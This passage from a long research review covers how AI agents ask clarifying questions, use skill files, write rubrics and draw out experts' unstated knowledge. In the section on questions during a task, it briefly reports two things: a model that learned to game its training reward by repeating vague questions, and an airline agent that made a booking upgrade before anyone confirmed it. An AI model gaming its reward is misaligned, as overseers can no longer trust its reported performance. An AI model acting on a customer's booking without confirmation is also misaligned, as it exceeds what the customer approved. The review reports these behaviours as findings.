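When the researchers removed the answerability score from the reward, success dropped to 24.4 per cent. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt the agent by cluttering the text it works from, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 per cent, which seems too little to explain a 12-point drop in success. An early version of the model, before reinforcement learning, had a slightly higher share (38 per cent) and still solved only 24.2 per cent of the reports, though it asked just 1.5 questions on average. Removing the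 importance weights lowered success to 32.0 per cent.

### Questions during a task

An agent that uses tools often discovers that it lacks information only when something fails, for instance because an order has two possible payment methods. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model on conversations with a simulated shop's customers. The model reads the record after each tool call and decides whether to ask the user a question.

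Its reward resembles CIGAsk's first one, but it is based on predicting the user's written goal instead of an answer. The model calculates the probability it assigns to the text of the goal, averaged over the words, before and after each question and reply. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of size 6 trainers for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange scored −0.05 because the reply added nothing new. Asking for the payment method elicited the gift card number and scored 0.65. Asking nothing scores exactly 0, which is better than asking a useless question.

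In early trials, the model learned to endlessly repeat vague questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" because the simulated customer answered each one with the next part of the goal. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated customer that answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

Across five different agents, the added model raised average success from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. It asked 1.2 questions per task and lengthened the interaction by only 0.3 steps. An untrained model more than four times its size, doing the same job, lowered success slightly. The added model raised success by 5.4 points on airline tasks, which it had never trained on, and by 1.4 points on shopping tasks. However, there were only 50 airline tasks, so a different result on one task changes the success rate by two points.

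Better questions could not make up for agents that did the work badly. One of the five agents succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, even when the customer explained everything at the start. In another case, a traveller wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", without saying whether this covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The question about this was sensible, but it came after the agent had made the upgrade without anyone confirming the change.

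### What the methods reward

The four methods differ in what they count as a good question, and in what researchers must have written down before training can begin.

| Method | What earns the reward | What must exist in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Hidden details that appear in the final description | The full description |
| CIGAsk | A reply that makes the correct answer more probable, and asking only when the question is ambiguous | The correct answer and a label for ambiguity |
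| CLARITI | Questions that are new, specific, answerable and about useful kinds of information | The full report and a weight for each kind |
| Deng and colleagues | A reply that makes the user's goal more probable | The full goal |

CIGAsk comes closest to rewarding the value of information, because it gives no reward for a reply that leaves the answer unchanged. Recovered utility gives credit for every hidden detail, whether or not this user cares about it. Even the weighted version doesn't distinguish a picture for a furniture catalogue from one for a cereal advertisement. A reward based on the text of the goal may favour details that are hard to guess, such as a long card number, over a short word that changes the whole task.

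None of the rewards depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so an agent trained with them has no more reason to ask before paying an invoice than before drafting the payment. A designer could change this by penalizing mistakes more heavily in training tasks where they would do more harm.

All four at least judge a question by something other than how good it sounds. When Deng and colleagues replaced their reward with a language model's rating of each question, success on shopping tasks stayed the same, but success on airline tasks fell from 17.3 to 8.0 per cent, well below the 14.3 per cent without any questions.

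### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The method would work well for part of the accountant's problem. Researchers could collect complete requests for monthly reports, hide the sentence about the September budget in one and the ban on opening payroll files in another, and train a model to ask for the missing information. This might even help with missing constraints, which untrained agents hardly ever ask about. None of the four studies set out to train agents to ask about forbidden actions, but the method doesn't rule it out.

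Training that hides parts of a complete specification can't hide what was never in it. Suppose the accountant's complete request doesn't mention refunds that conceal an overspend, because they never thought to write that down. A model in training might ask, "Could a one-off refund be hiding an overspend on any line?" This is an excellent question, but the simulated user of Pranav M R and colleagues is instructed to say it has no preference about anything the specification doesn't cover, so the question earns no reward. CLARITI's reward would go further and count it as unanswerable. Over thousands of conversations, training could therefore steer models away from the questions that uncover an expert's unwritten knowledge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the full report contains.

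How serious this is depends on whether the skill carries over. A model that has learned to ask precise questions about limits and exceptions may keep asking them when it works with a real accountant, who can answer from memory. The model's training still helped when the participants with the photographs wrote their own prompts and left out details without being told to, but they could find every answer by looking. They were also crowdworkers doing a task that requires no expertise, and none of the four studies tested its model with working specialists.

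Some people can't answer even a good question because they don't yet know exactly what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated such a user in *DiscoverLLM*. The simulated user starts with a few vague wishes, such as a poem about an animal, and can express a more specific one (a pet, then a cat) only after the assistant has suggested it or shown it in a draft. A model from earlier research, trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, did badly because the user couldn't answer them. Models that learned to offer options and drafts uncovered about 10 per cent more of the wishes than the best alternative. In a study with 75 crowdworkers, people were more satisfied with such a model and finished their writing sooner.

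This simulated user is more like an accountant who recognises a suspicious ledger line but can't say why it is suspicious. However, its hidden preferences also come from text. A language model produced them by listing the requirements that a finished story, article or drawing already met, so the training didn't cover any requirement missing from the list.

Choosing different details to hide might narrow the gap. These studies removed details from requests largely at random, sometimes favoring important ones, whereas real people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. Cognitive task analysis records what experts leave out. For example, one study filmed surgeons teaching an emergency airway operation and identified the steps each surgeon skipped. A training set that hid those steps would still contain only knowledge that someone had eventually put into words, but its omissions would be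 ones that experts actually make.

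## Edge cases that only specialists identify

An accountant may leave an exception out of a request because an accounting standard already covers it, because everyone in the office knows it, or because they think of it only when a report gets it wrong. An agent can look up the standard, but someone has to tell it about the office's habits, and the accountant may not remember the third kind of exception until the agent produces a flawed report. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for AI systems' work, describes similar sources for grading criteria: professional standards such as statutes, expectations that users never state, and faults in earlier work.

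### Exceptions that are already written down

Engineers who estimate flood risk from American river records normally follow the US Geological Survey's standard method. They fit a skewed curve, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, to the logarithms of each year's highest flow, then use it to estimate the size of flood to expect once in, say, a hundred years. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), a benchmark that measures whether skill files help agents, includes a task that depends on this method. Without a skill file, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong curve, and they passed in 1.9 per cent of runs. With a skill file that named the method and showed how to calculate it, they passed in 68.5 per cent.

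A finance task in the same benchmark uses 13F filings, the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list their holdings. No agent completed it unaided. A file explaining where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare two quarters also raised the pass rate to 68.5 per cent.

An agent could learn either rule by asking a user who happened to know it. A hydrologist, for example, could name the right curve in a few words. But the agent would first have to infer that a standard method might exist, and it could then usually look the method up without interrupting anyone. The Log-Pearson curve was probably in the models' training data, so the file may have helped mainly by indicating that this task called for it.

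### How much skill files help

Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times with skill files and three times without. Programs checked the results, so no grader's opinion was involved. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7). In finance and economics it was 14.2.

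The 142 contributors came from universities and industry and submitted 400 tasks, of which 87 were accepted. They took the skill files from public repositories or wrote them from experience. Each file had to apply to a whole class of problems without revealing the answer to any particular one. The benchmark's rule against machine-written text covers the task instructions but not the skill files, so a model may have helped write some of the files. The files therefore contain vetted know-how, but not necessarily from licensed specialists.

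The choice of tasks and files also made a large gain more likely. Reviewers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and the files they chose averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for skill files in general. A file that an accountant downloads from a public collection will probably help less.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skill files. In each case, one session wrote the files and a fresh session used them to do the task. The table gives the pass rates as percentages.

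| Agent | No file | Model-written files | Contributors' files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

These losses of 8 to 12 points are much larger than in an earlier version of the benchmark. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), cites a loss of 1.3 points for that version and a gain of 16.2 points from the contributors' files. But the larger losses don't show that the models knew less about the subject. The researchers read 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI closely, and in 10 of them the agent had never opened the files. In some Claude Code runs, writing the files took effort away from the task. The experiment therefore doesn't separate what the models knew from how they stored it and whether they found it again.

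Contributors' files didn't always help either. Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some files prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked, some replaced a better method the agent would have chosen itself, and some relied on a tool the agent couldn't repair when it failed. Li and colleagues trace all three faults to files that describe one correct method but leave out the edge cases where it doesn't apply.

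Standard-length files raised success by 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7, although only five tasks had files that long. A page on the few things an agent can't infer may therefore help more than a file in which an expert tries to cover every exception.

### Rules that only people on the spot know

One engineering task in the benchmark requires agents to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The scan's file format records coordinates but no unit of length. One model-written skill file stated as fact that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion. Agents that used the file did every other step correctly but reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The contributor's file included a warning not to assume millimetres.

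Ten days after these runs, the researchers changed the test so that it accepted the millimetre reading too. Evidently the data alone didn't show which reading was correct, and engineering knowledge wouldn't have helped, but whoever operated the scanner could have answered in one word.

Clarifying questions work best for gaps like a missing coordinate unit. "What unit are the coordinates in?" is short and easy to answer, and a wrong guess ruins the result. But nothing prompts the agent to ask, just as nothing prompted agents to ask about missing constraints in *AM-BENCH*. The dispatcher's unwritten 25-minute limit on rides is even harder to notice, because a missing unit at least leaves a visible blank. Published examples of unwritten rules like this are scarce, because a test can include only rules that somebody has written down.

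### Faults that come to light in a draft

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark built mostly from real incidents at work, describes a manager who wants a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. Such a plan sets out what an employee must improve to keep the job. The engineer is technically strong, but three colleagues have quit and blamed his behaviour. According to the files, he also once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and is the only person who maintains three critical systems, which have hardly any documentation.

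Every leading model wrote a conventional plan, with collaborative and subjective goals, and scored zero. Maloo had anticipated how the engineer could challenge such goals in court. He could say that his colleagues refused to cooperate in code reviews, or that the manager's standard of professionalism was biased. A safer plan sets goals that he can meet alone and that others can check, such as writing documentation a junior engineer can follow without asking questions.

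Maloo describes criteria like these as the corrections a senior practitioner would make to a junior colleague's first draft. The benchmark contains no observations of experts marking drafts, but a manager who couldn't list the criteria in advance would plausibly still object to "demonstrate professionalism" in a draft. Some lawyers might also object to the recommended plan, because treating an employee as a future opponent after he once sued someone else could itself look like retaliation.

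Clarifying questions are poorly suited to finding faults of this kind. The files already mention the lawsuit and the undocumented systems, so the agent has the facts. It would need to ask whether the plan is meant to help the engineer improve or to stand up in court, but an agent that can ask this has already recognised the problem. The manager may not know the answer, since the relevant specialist is an employment lawyer. Showing a draft to the right person may reveal such a fault more easily than asking a question.

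### Recognising the real problem without a hint

The engineer's plan is one of 223 tasks in *KWBench*, in fields such as acquisitions, contracts, clinical pharmacy, fraud and office politics. Of the tasks, 185 come from real incidents, and Maloo adapted the other 38 from existing benchmarks. The models get ordinary working material, a code interpreter and a request for a deliverable, with no indication of the kind of problem. Maloo also rewrote passages that gave the answer away, such as a note in a contract file that called certain terms "surprisingly loose".

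Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria in three groups of five. The mandatory group tests whether the response recognised the problem and avoided the predicted mistakes. A response that fails any of these scores zero. For the rest,

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × share of depth criteria met + 0.25 × share of excellence criteria met.

A response that meets all the mandatory criteria, three of the five depth criteria and one of the five excellence criteria scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.66.

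The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9 per cent of tasks, and GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1 per cent. There were 107 tasks that no model passed. Opus 4.6 still met about 60 per cent of the criteria for depth on the tasks it failed, so a manager could receive a thorough, well-organised document that addresses the wrong problem.

In a typical miss, the model accepts what someone says without accounting for what that person stands to gain.

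| Material | What models did | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus scheme for finding software bugs has raised the number found by 316 per cent | Praised the scheme | In 67 per cent of cases, the developer who found the bug had written the faulty code |
| A sales executive presents 50 pages of bad market news to justify a flat target | Negotiated mildly | The executive beats the target by 14 per cent every quarter, and a low one secures a bonus |
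| A company will raise its prices in 60 days and needs an email to customers | Wrote a professional email | Customers can sign long contracts at the old price first |
| A buyer offers to acquire a company, with a 48-hour deadline and 60 days of exclusivity | Valued the company from its forecast cash flows | The buyer's hurry suggests that the price is low |

A clarifying question could help with some of these cases. The agent might ask the manager whether existing contracts let customers add users before the increase, or who finds most of the bugs. But as with the engineer's plan, the answers are usually already in the material, and the agent would have to suspect a problem before it looked for them.

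The low scores should be interpreted cautiously for several reasons. If a model had a 77.5 per cent chance of meeting each of five mandatory criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all five on only 28 per cent of tasks (0.775⁵ ≈ 0.28). Requiring a model to meet every mandatory criterion suits a legal document, where one bad clause can undo the rest, but it makes a moderately good performance look very poor. No human professionals took the test, so nobody knows how many would pass. Some of the interpretations the test expects are also debatable. For example, a buyer may set a 48-hour deadline because its financing is about to run out.

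After consultations with practitioners, at least three language models drafted criteria for each task from notes on the expert reading, and Maloo chose among the drafts. The same kinds of model that missed the problems could help write tests for them once someone had explained the problems. Maloo says models can define the relevant concepts when asked directly but don't apply them unprompted. This is plausible, but the benchmark didn't include reruns with a hint, so its results don't show whether the models failed to notice a problem or couldn't solve it.

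### Criteria written by doctors and by models

If specialists raise exceptions that models overlook, comparing the criteria each writes for the same work should reveal the difference. Medicine has the largest collection for this comparison. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of health conversations published in 2025, includes 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for judging a model's replies. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-14B, write criteria for some of these conversations without showing it the physicians' criteria.

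In one conversation, a person in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if complications arise. The table pairs some of the physicians' 14 criteria with the closest of the model's 10.

| Physicians | Model |
|---|---|
| Arrange immediate transport with the post's staff, by ambulance, local help or private means if safe | Give clear steps for contacting emergency services or arranging transport |
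| Explain common complications, including breech position, a prolapsed cord and shoulder dystocia (the baby's shoulders getting stuck) | List warning signs such as heavy bleeding, fetal distress and prolonged labour |
| If the cord comes out first, raise the hips and don't push it back | – |
| Don't recommend manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform on themselves | Don't suggest treatment that needs equipment the post lacks |
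| Don't recommend steam from boiled eucalyptus or neem for a fever | – |
| Stress that time is critical | Don't advise waiting more than one or two hours for a complication to resolve |
| – | Admit uncertainty where appropriate |

The physicians' criterion about manoeuvres is a good example of an edge case, because a textbook technique for freeing the baby's shoulders is sound advice for a midwife but useless to the person giving birth. The model's criteria are sensible but would suit almost any emergency far from a hospital. General criteria are also less useful for grading. Dhole and Agichtein found that good and bad answers often tied because both met the general criteria, while criteria written for the particular question separated the answers better.

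The model's lists had no close match for 56 per cent of the physicians' criteria, according to an automatic measure of similarity. This fell to 41 per cent when the model was first given the physicians' criteria for similar questions. Some of the physicians' knowledge therefore applied to more than one question, and the model could use it once someone had written it down.

Some of the model's errors were clerical. In the childbirth example, five of its ten criteria describe good conduct but carry negative points, so a grader would deduct points from an answer for being safe. This may help explain why physicians' own answers averaged slightly below zero on the model's criteria. A larger model would probably avoid this error, so the experiment is better evidence about small models than about what medical knowledge AI systems in general lack.

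*RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two other ways model-written criteria fail. They can omit something essential, which leaves a factual error unchecked, or be worded so loosely that a wrong answer passes.

### Stronger models and better methods

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to write criteria and tested them by the rankings they produced. Eight older and newer models answered each question, and the researchers ranked the answers once by GPT-5.1's criteria and once by the experts'. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. GPT-5.1's first drafts of the criteria averaged 0.36 across question sets in finance, law, medicine, consumer advice and other fields. The researchers' full method raised the average to 0.43, with the best agreement in finance and law (0.52).

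The method starts from five draft lists, keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's, and then looks for gaps in it. In the most productive step, the model writes deliberately poor answers that the list might fail to catch. A separate reviewer, which sees only the question and one such answer, names the answer's faults, and the model turns these into new criteria. That step alone raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. Models, like people, seem to find some criteria more easily when they have flawed work to examine.

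The way the first list of criteria is chosen has a weakness with edge cases, where specialists matter most. If both models overlook an exception, all their answers fail the criterion that tests for it, so that criterion doesn't help distinguish between the answers. A draft list with several such criteria is less likely to be chosen, although later steps can restore those criteria.

Two results favour model-written criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model with the criteria their method had produced, and its score on physicians' criteria for new health questions rose by a relative 20.5 per cent. The method still relied on experts, because it had seen a physician's example answer to each training question. In web development, *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that people comparing two websites agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time when they used human-written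 criteria and 90 per cent when they used model-written ones. But two people can agree because they both overlook the same fault, and most of a web page's requirements are visible on the page.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen to be difficult, often because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The best systems that write their own criteria picked the answer people preferred about 58 per cent of the time. With criteria written by people, models picked it 27 percentage points more often. However, much of what the models left out of their criteria was hardly specialist knowledge. One of the paper's examples is that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks. When criteria written by people work better than a model's, specialist knowledge is therefore not always the reason.

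The word "missed" may also be misleading, because both *RubricRAG* and *RubricBench* assume that the human list is complete. They count a model's criterion as a hallucination if it matches nothing on that list. In the childbirth example, the criterion about admitting uncertainty would count as a hallucination, although many doctors would surely accept it.

Newer models may need less help from skill files, but the evidence is limited. In *SkillsBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher pass rate without the files than Opus 4.7 did in the same harness (45.7 per cent versus 42.1) and gained less from them (8.4 points versus 11.1). But GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rate without the files (51.5 per cent), still gained 15.8 points.

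### When experts disagree

Two of the physicians' criteria for the childbirth question seem to contradict each other. One awards seven points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, while the other deducts ten for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

Doctors' answers also score poorly on criteria written by doctors. Dhole and Agichtein scored the answers that doctors had written for HealthBench and found that they earned an average of only 37 per cent of the available points. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that these answers didn't score highly, so declined to treat them as model answers. These scores measure agreement between doctors only indirectly. The doctors may have written short answers, which lose points against a long list of criteria, and Dhole and Agichtein used a small language model to do the scoring. Still, the results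 suggest that one doctor's considered answer leaves out much of what other doctors would look for.

Researchers often remove this kind of disagreement before anyone measures it. For *RubricBench*, two people separately wrote criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer kept only what they agreed on. This makes the test fairer, but it would also remove an exception that only one of the two had thought of, which might be the kind that takes unusual experience to notice. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped a whole set of chemistry questions because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

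Professionals often disagree even when they judge finished work, and in GDPval they agreed only 71 per cent of the time. An agent that asks one accountant about exceptions will therefore learn only that accountant's exceptions. That may be enough for the November report, because the same accountant has to approve it. A skill file for a whole firm should probably have more than one author.

### What "only specialists" can mean

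None of these studies gave the same requests to specialists, educated people outside the field and models, then recorded which exceptions each group raised. Without that comparison, "only specialists" means at most that people with experience of a task have raised points that particular models did not raise unprompted.

When a rule is published, the specialist's advantage is knowing that it applies. The flood task suggests that a short file can convey much of this knowledge. Knowledge of local rules comes from a person's position, not their training. The staff of the rural health post know which hospital can take a patient tonight and who has a car, which a leading obstetrician in another country would not know. An agent with a question about a local rule may therefore need to ask someone other than the person who set the task.

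The case for specialists is strongest for faults that remain when every fact is already in the file, as with the engineer's lawsuit. The evidence for these faults is also the weakest, because no specialist has taken the test. The refund that hides an overspend in the November report is one such fault, since the ledger shows both amounts. Once an accountant has written down that a refund can hide an overspend, an agent can check every line for one-off credits and notice the next hidden overspend without an accountant.

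## Drawing out a specification through interviews, drafts and corrections

A rule about hidden refunds helps the agent only after the accountant has put it into words, and a clarifying question about one month's report may never prompt the accountant to do so. To learn more than such questions reveal, a model can interview the expert before the work begins, infer rules from the expert's past work or corrections, or ask the expert for help when it gets stuck. Experts can also keep written explanations that every later agent reads.

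### Interviews led by a model

In *Interrogatory LLM* (2026), the software writer Martin Fowler describes how to have a language model write a specification by interviewing a person. The person gives the model an aim and any useful sources, and tells it to ask for everything else it needs. The model then writes up the answers as a document for another session, perhaps with a different model. Fowler first saw this described well on Harper Reed's blog. Reed insists that the model ask only one question at a time, and Fowler found that the model needed frequent reminders to do so. A model can also interview an expert to check whether an existing specification is accurate, which may suit people who find reviewing documents hard. Fowler recommends all this from experience and gives no measurements.

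*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, describes an early experiment on the idea. In their method, GATE (generative active task elicitation), a model asks open questions or invents borderline cases for the person to judge, then uses the answers to predict what the person would want in new cases. The researchers compared GATE with prompts that people wrote themselves and with examples that people labelled, using three small tasks: recommending content, judging moral questions and deciding which email addresses are valid. GATE often drew out more useful information than the prompts or labels did. People also reported that answering took less effort and brought up considerations they had not thought of. But none of the tasks resembled a specialist's long job.

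Later studies moved on to longer interviews, mostly about software, where analysts have always questioned clients before anyone builds anything. In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o led 33 such interviews with students, who played the client after reading a description of a hair salon or a chain of ski resorts. The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resorts, and checked how many appeared in each interview's summary. With a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard" the client with questions, the model fully recovered 61 per cent of the requirements and partly recovered another 13 per cent. A much longer prompt full of interviewing advice did worse, and two of the salon's requirements never came up in any interview that used it.

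This doesn't show whether a human interviewer would have recovered more. Korn and colleagues compared the model with people only on common interviewing mistakes, such as badly ordered questions or a missing summary. The model made about as many as students with some training did in 18 interviews. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compares single questions, though an interview made up of good questions can still miss a whole subject. In its two controlled experiments, GPT-4o's follow-up questions were at least as clear, relevant and informative as people's, and better when the model had a list of common interviewer mistakes to avoid.

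The students had also read the answers a few minutes earlier, whereas an accountant has to recall them. In one exchange that came closer to an expert's situation, the model asked a student to describe how a customer would make a booking, and the student replied, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?" The model then proposed a booking process step by step. Suggestions like this keep an interview moving, but the specification may end up recording an idea of the model's that the client accepted only because it sounded reasonable.

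### Interviewing from a checklist

When models choose their own questions, they often miss whole subjects. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven models interview a simulated client about 101 websites, with a limit of 20 turns. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32 per cent of the requirements the client hadn't stated. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns and found 13 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six and found 8 per cent. The models found almost none of the requirements about visual style.

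In *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team then built OntoAgent, an interviewer that works from a checklist. Experts supplied the three main headings: interaction, content and style. A model read descriptions of other websites and filled in the topics under each heading, such as search, and the details to settle under each topic, such as filters and sorting. During an interview, OntoAgent starts with the details that seem most relevant to the request, reorders the rest after each answer, and drops topics the client doesn't need. The table compares OntoAgent with other ways of choosing questions, all tested on the same 101 websites.

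| How the interviewer chose its questions | Unstated requirements recovered | Style requirements recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 13% | under 1% |
| With Korn and colleagues' short prompt | 39% | 9% |
| With guidance on common interviewer mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| From the checklist (OntoAgent) | 69% | 55% |

A three-sentence prompt tripled the share of requirements recovered, so the low scores in *ReqElicitGym* partly reflect how little direction the models had. The checklist helped most with style, which the other interviewers seldom asked about. The checklist had an advantage in this test, though, because it was built from websites in the same collection as the test websites, and its three headings match the benchmark's categories of hidden requirements.

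A checklist should therefore work best for kinds of jobs that people have specified many times. A checklist built from other firms' requests for monthly reports would probably include confidential files and the choice of budget, so the agent would ask about payroll even if nothing in the accountant's request suggested it. The checklist would include hidden refunds only if another accountant had mentioned them.

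Evidence from people is more limited. Six students who played clients rated OntoAgent 5.87 out of 7 for effectiveness, compared with 5.11 for the next best interviewer, but nobody counted the requirements it recovered from them. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that participants in AI-led research interviews were generally positive but found deep probing lacking and some questions repetitive. Cognitive task analysis relies on deep probing to reach the steps that experts no longer notice, so a lack of it matters more when eliciting an accountant's tacit knowledge than a salon's opening hours.

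### Rules inferred from the expert's own work

A model can also work out what experts do from examples, without interviewing them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using maths tutoring for children in the first five years of school. An earlier project had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step method for responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 short tutoring conversations to GPT-4o. Each ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o then wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

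In a preregistered experiment, groups of 85 to 99 people with no experience of tutoring maths received one of several sets of steps, or none, and each person replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers calculated how far the novices' scores fell below the experts'.

| Guidance the novices received | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
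| None | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote from the conversations, with a limit of three | 0.46 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Steps from the interviews helped no more than steps the model wrote from general knowledge. The model did better only when it could both see the experts' replies and write as many steps as it liked.

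The advantage over the interview-based steps was mainly in the scores for caring. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. The model's steps included acknowledging the pupil's effort at the start and offering encouragement at the end, while the experts' method listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. A novice with a few minutes to learn the method could easily overlook it, so the experts may have known that encouragement mattered but presented it less clearly. But presentation can't be the whole explanation, because the steps GPT-4o wrote without the conversations also included two about caring, and they worked less well. Another weakness is that a model did the scoring, and it may score warm phrases higher than a child would.

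For the monthly report, the equivalent material would be the accountant's past reports and the ledgers behind them. If the accountant had commented several times on lines that were exactly on budget, a model might detect that each one contained a refund. This would take none of the accountant's time. But the old reports can't show which files the accountant avoided opening, or which checks found nothing worth mentioning.

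### Corrections to a draft

Experts who correct a draft show the difference between what the agent produced and what they wanted. Many professionals would like to work with agents this way, including those at Google DeepMind who asked for rough drafts and small test runs. Normally a correction improves only that draft, and the next one repeats the mistake. Wolter, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems*, built a system called Seedentia that tries to learn the rule behind each correction:

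1. The system reads a research paper and suggests three questions for further study.
2. An expert rates the suggestions from 1 to 5 and edits them until satisfied.
3. A language model compares each question before and after editing, and writes up to three rules that might explain the changes.
4. The system adds these rules to its instructions for the next paper and the next expert.

Five researchers who study how people read charts, all doctoral students or postdocs, used the system one after another on the same three papers. Sessions took about 45 to 60 minutes. The system derived 46 rules from 47 edited or approved questions, with 20 rules coming from one person and only one from another. The average rating of the suggestions before editing was 2.89 for the first expert, 4.11 for the fourth and 3.56 for the fifth.

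The rising ratings are weak evidence that the rules helped. The study had no control group, and each expert rated only the suggestions they received, so the later experts may have been easier to please. The third expert made the most changes, despite 22 rules from the first two. Wolter and colleagues suggest that better drafts encouraged deeper revision, but the expert may equally have disagreed with the earlier rules.

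Some of the rules were specific enough to reuse. After one expert replaced broad task types such as "exploratory" with "lookup, search, filtering", the system recorded a preference for tasks closely tied to how people use a chart. In other cases, the system inferred too much from an edit. When someone deleted the word "granularity", it inferred that they preferred concise language, although the word might just have been wrong. The expert could have quickly clarified the reason, but the system didn't show users most of what it had learned.

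The same problem would arise with the November report. If the accountant adds a comment on a line that is exactly on budget, the reason might be a rule to look for refunds, to comment on every large line or to say more about that department. An agent could show the accountant the rule it inferred and ask whether it always applies. This clarifying question would be easy to answer, though Wolter and colleagues did not test the approach.

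*KnowPilot* (Xi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant of the same name that stores users' corrections directly. It keeps the text before and after each edit, and instructions such as "Make this section more objective", and can draw on them later for similar documents. On topics from 24 fields, an automatic grader gave its articles 3.44 for content with GPT-4o, compared with 3.33 for an ordinary chatbot and 3.42 for Co-Storm, another writing system. KnowPilot took about a third as long as Co-Storm and was very slightly quicker than the chatbot. Xi and colleagues credit users' corrections for much of the time saved. However, KnowPilot also searches documents and plans an outline, and the researchers did not run it without the stored corrections, so the comparison doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

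### Calling on an expert during the work

An agent can start work without collecting knowledge in advance and ask for help when it fails. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. Their agent might try to mine stone with its bare hands, which the game doesn't allow. Even with the right tool, it might wander the surface looking for stone when a player would dig down.

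When the agent runs out of time on part of a task, it records a failure and tries again. After more than three failures in a row, it calls a human expert. A second model questions the expert, combines the answers with its own reasoning and writes a new plan for the agent. The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions that require several facts to answer, and then had it question a person. The model therefore learned how to question an expert, but a fixed rule determines when the expert is called.

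Ten people who had played Minecraft served as the experts, each for all 15 tasks. On the hard tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent succeeded 10 per cent of the time on its own. When experts read a log of what the agent had done and gave advice, the success rate rose to 68 per cent, and they spent 310 seconds per task. When the trained model asked them questions, the success rate was 82 per cent, and they spent 79 seconds per task. Most of the improvement in success came from having an expert, while the trained model mainly saved the expert time.

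The number of failures allowed before a call to the expert also matters. For the stone pickaxe, waiting for three failures instead of one reduced the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Waiting for more than three made success drop sharply.

Minecraft suits this method because failure is obvious in the game. For example, an agent can't make a stone pickaxe without stone. However, an agent writing a report could use the wrong budget and still finish without recording a failure. The experts' knowledge was also easy to state, and many game guides contain it. The experiment is good evidence that short, well-prepared questions can use an expert's time efficiently once an agent knows it is stuck, but it doesn't show that an agent would recognise a mistake that only an accountant can see.

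### Briefing files and codebase guides

People who work with agents for a long time often tire of explaining the same things and write them down. Programmers have described this in detail, but their accounts are case reports of their own projects, without a comparison group.

Zigler (2026), in *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding*, describes a five-hour competition in which Zigler spent about two hours preparing before any agent wrote code. The preparation had three parts:

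- Zigler wrote or dictated ten background documents, 9,386 words in all, including an account of how good teaching gets students to think.
- Zigler and an agent worked out a specification in conversation, including what to leave out.
- They divided the specification into 64 small tasks, each with its own criteria for completion.

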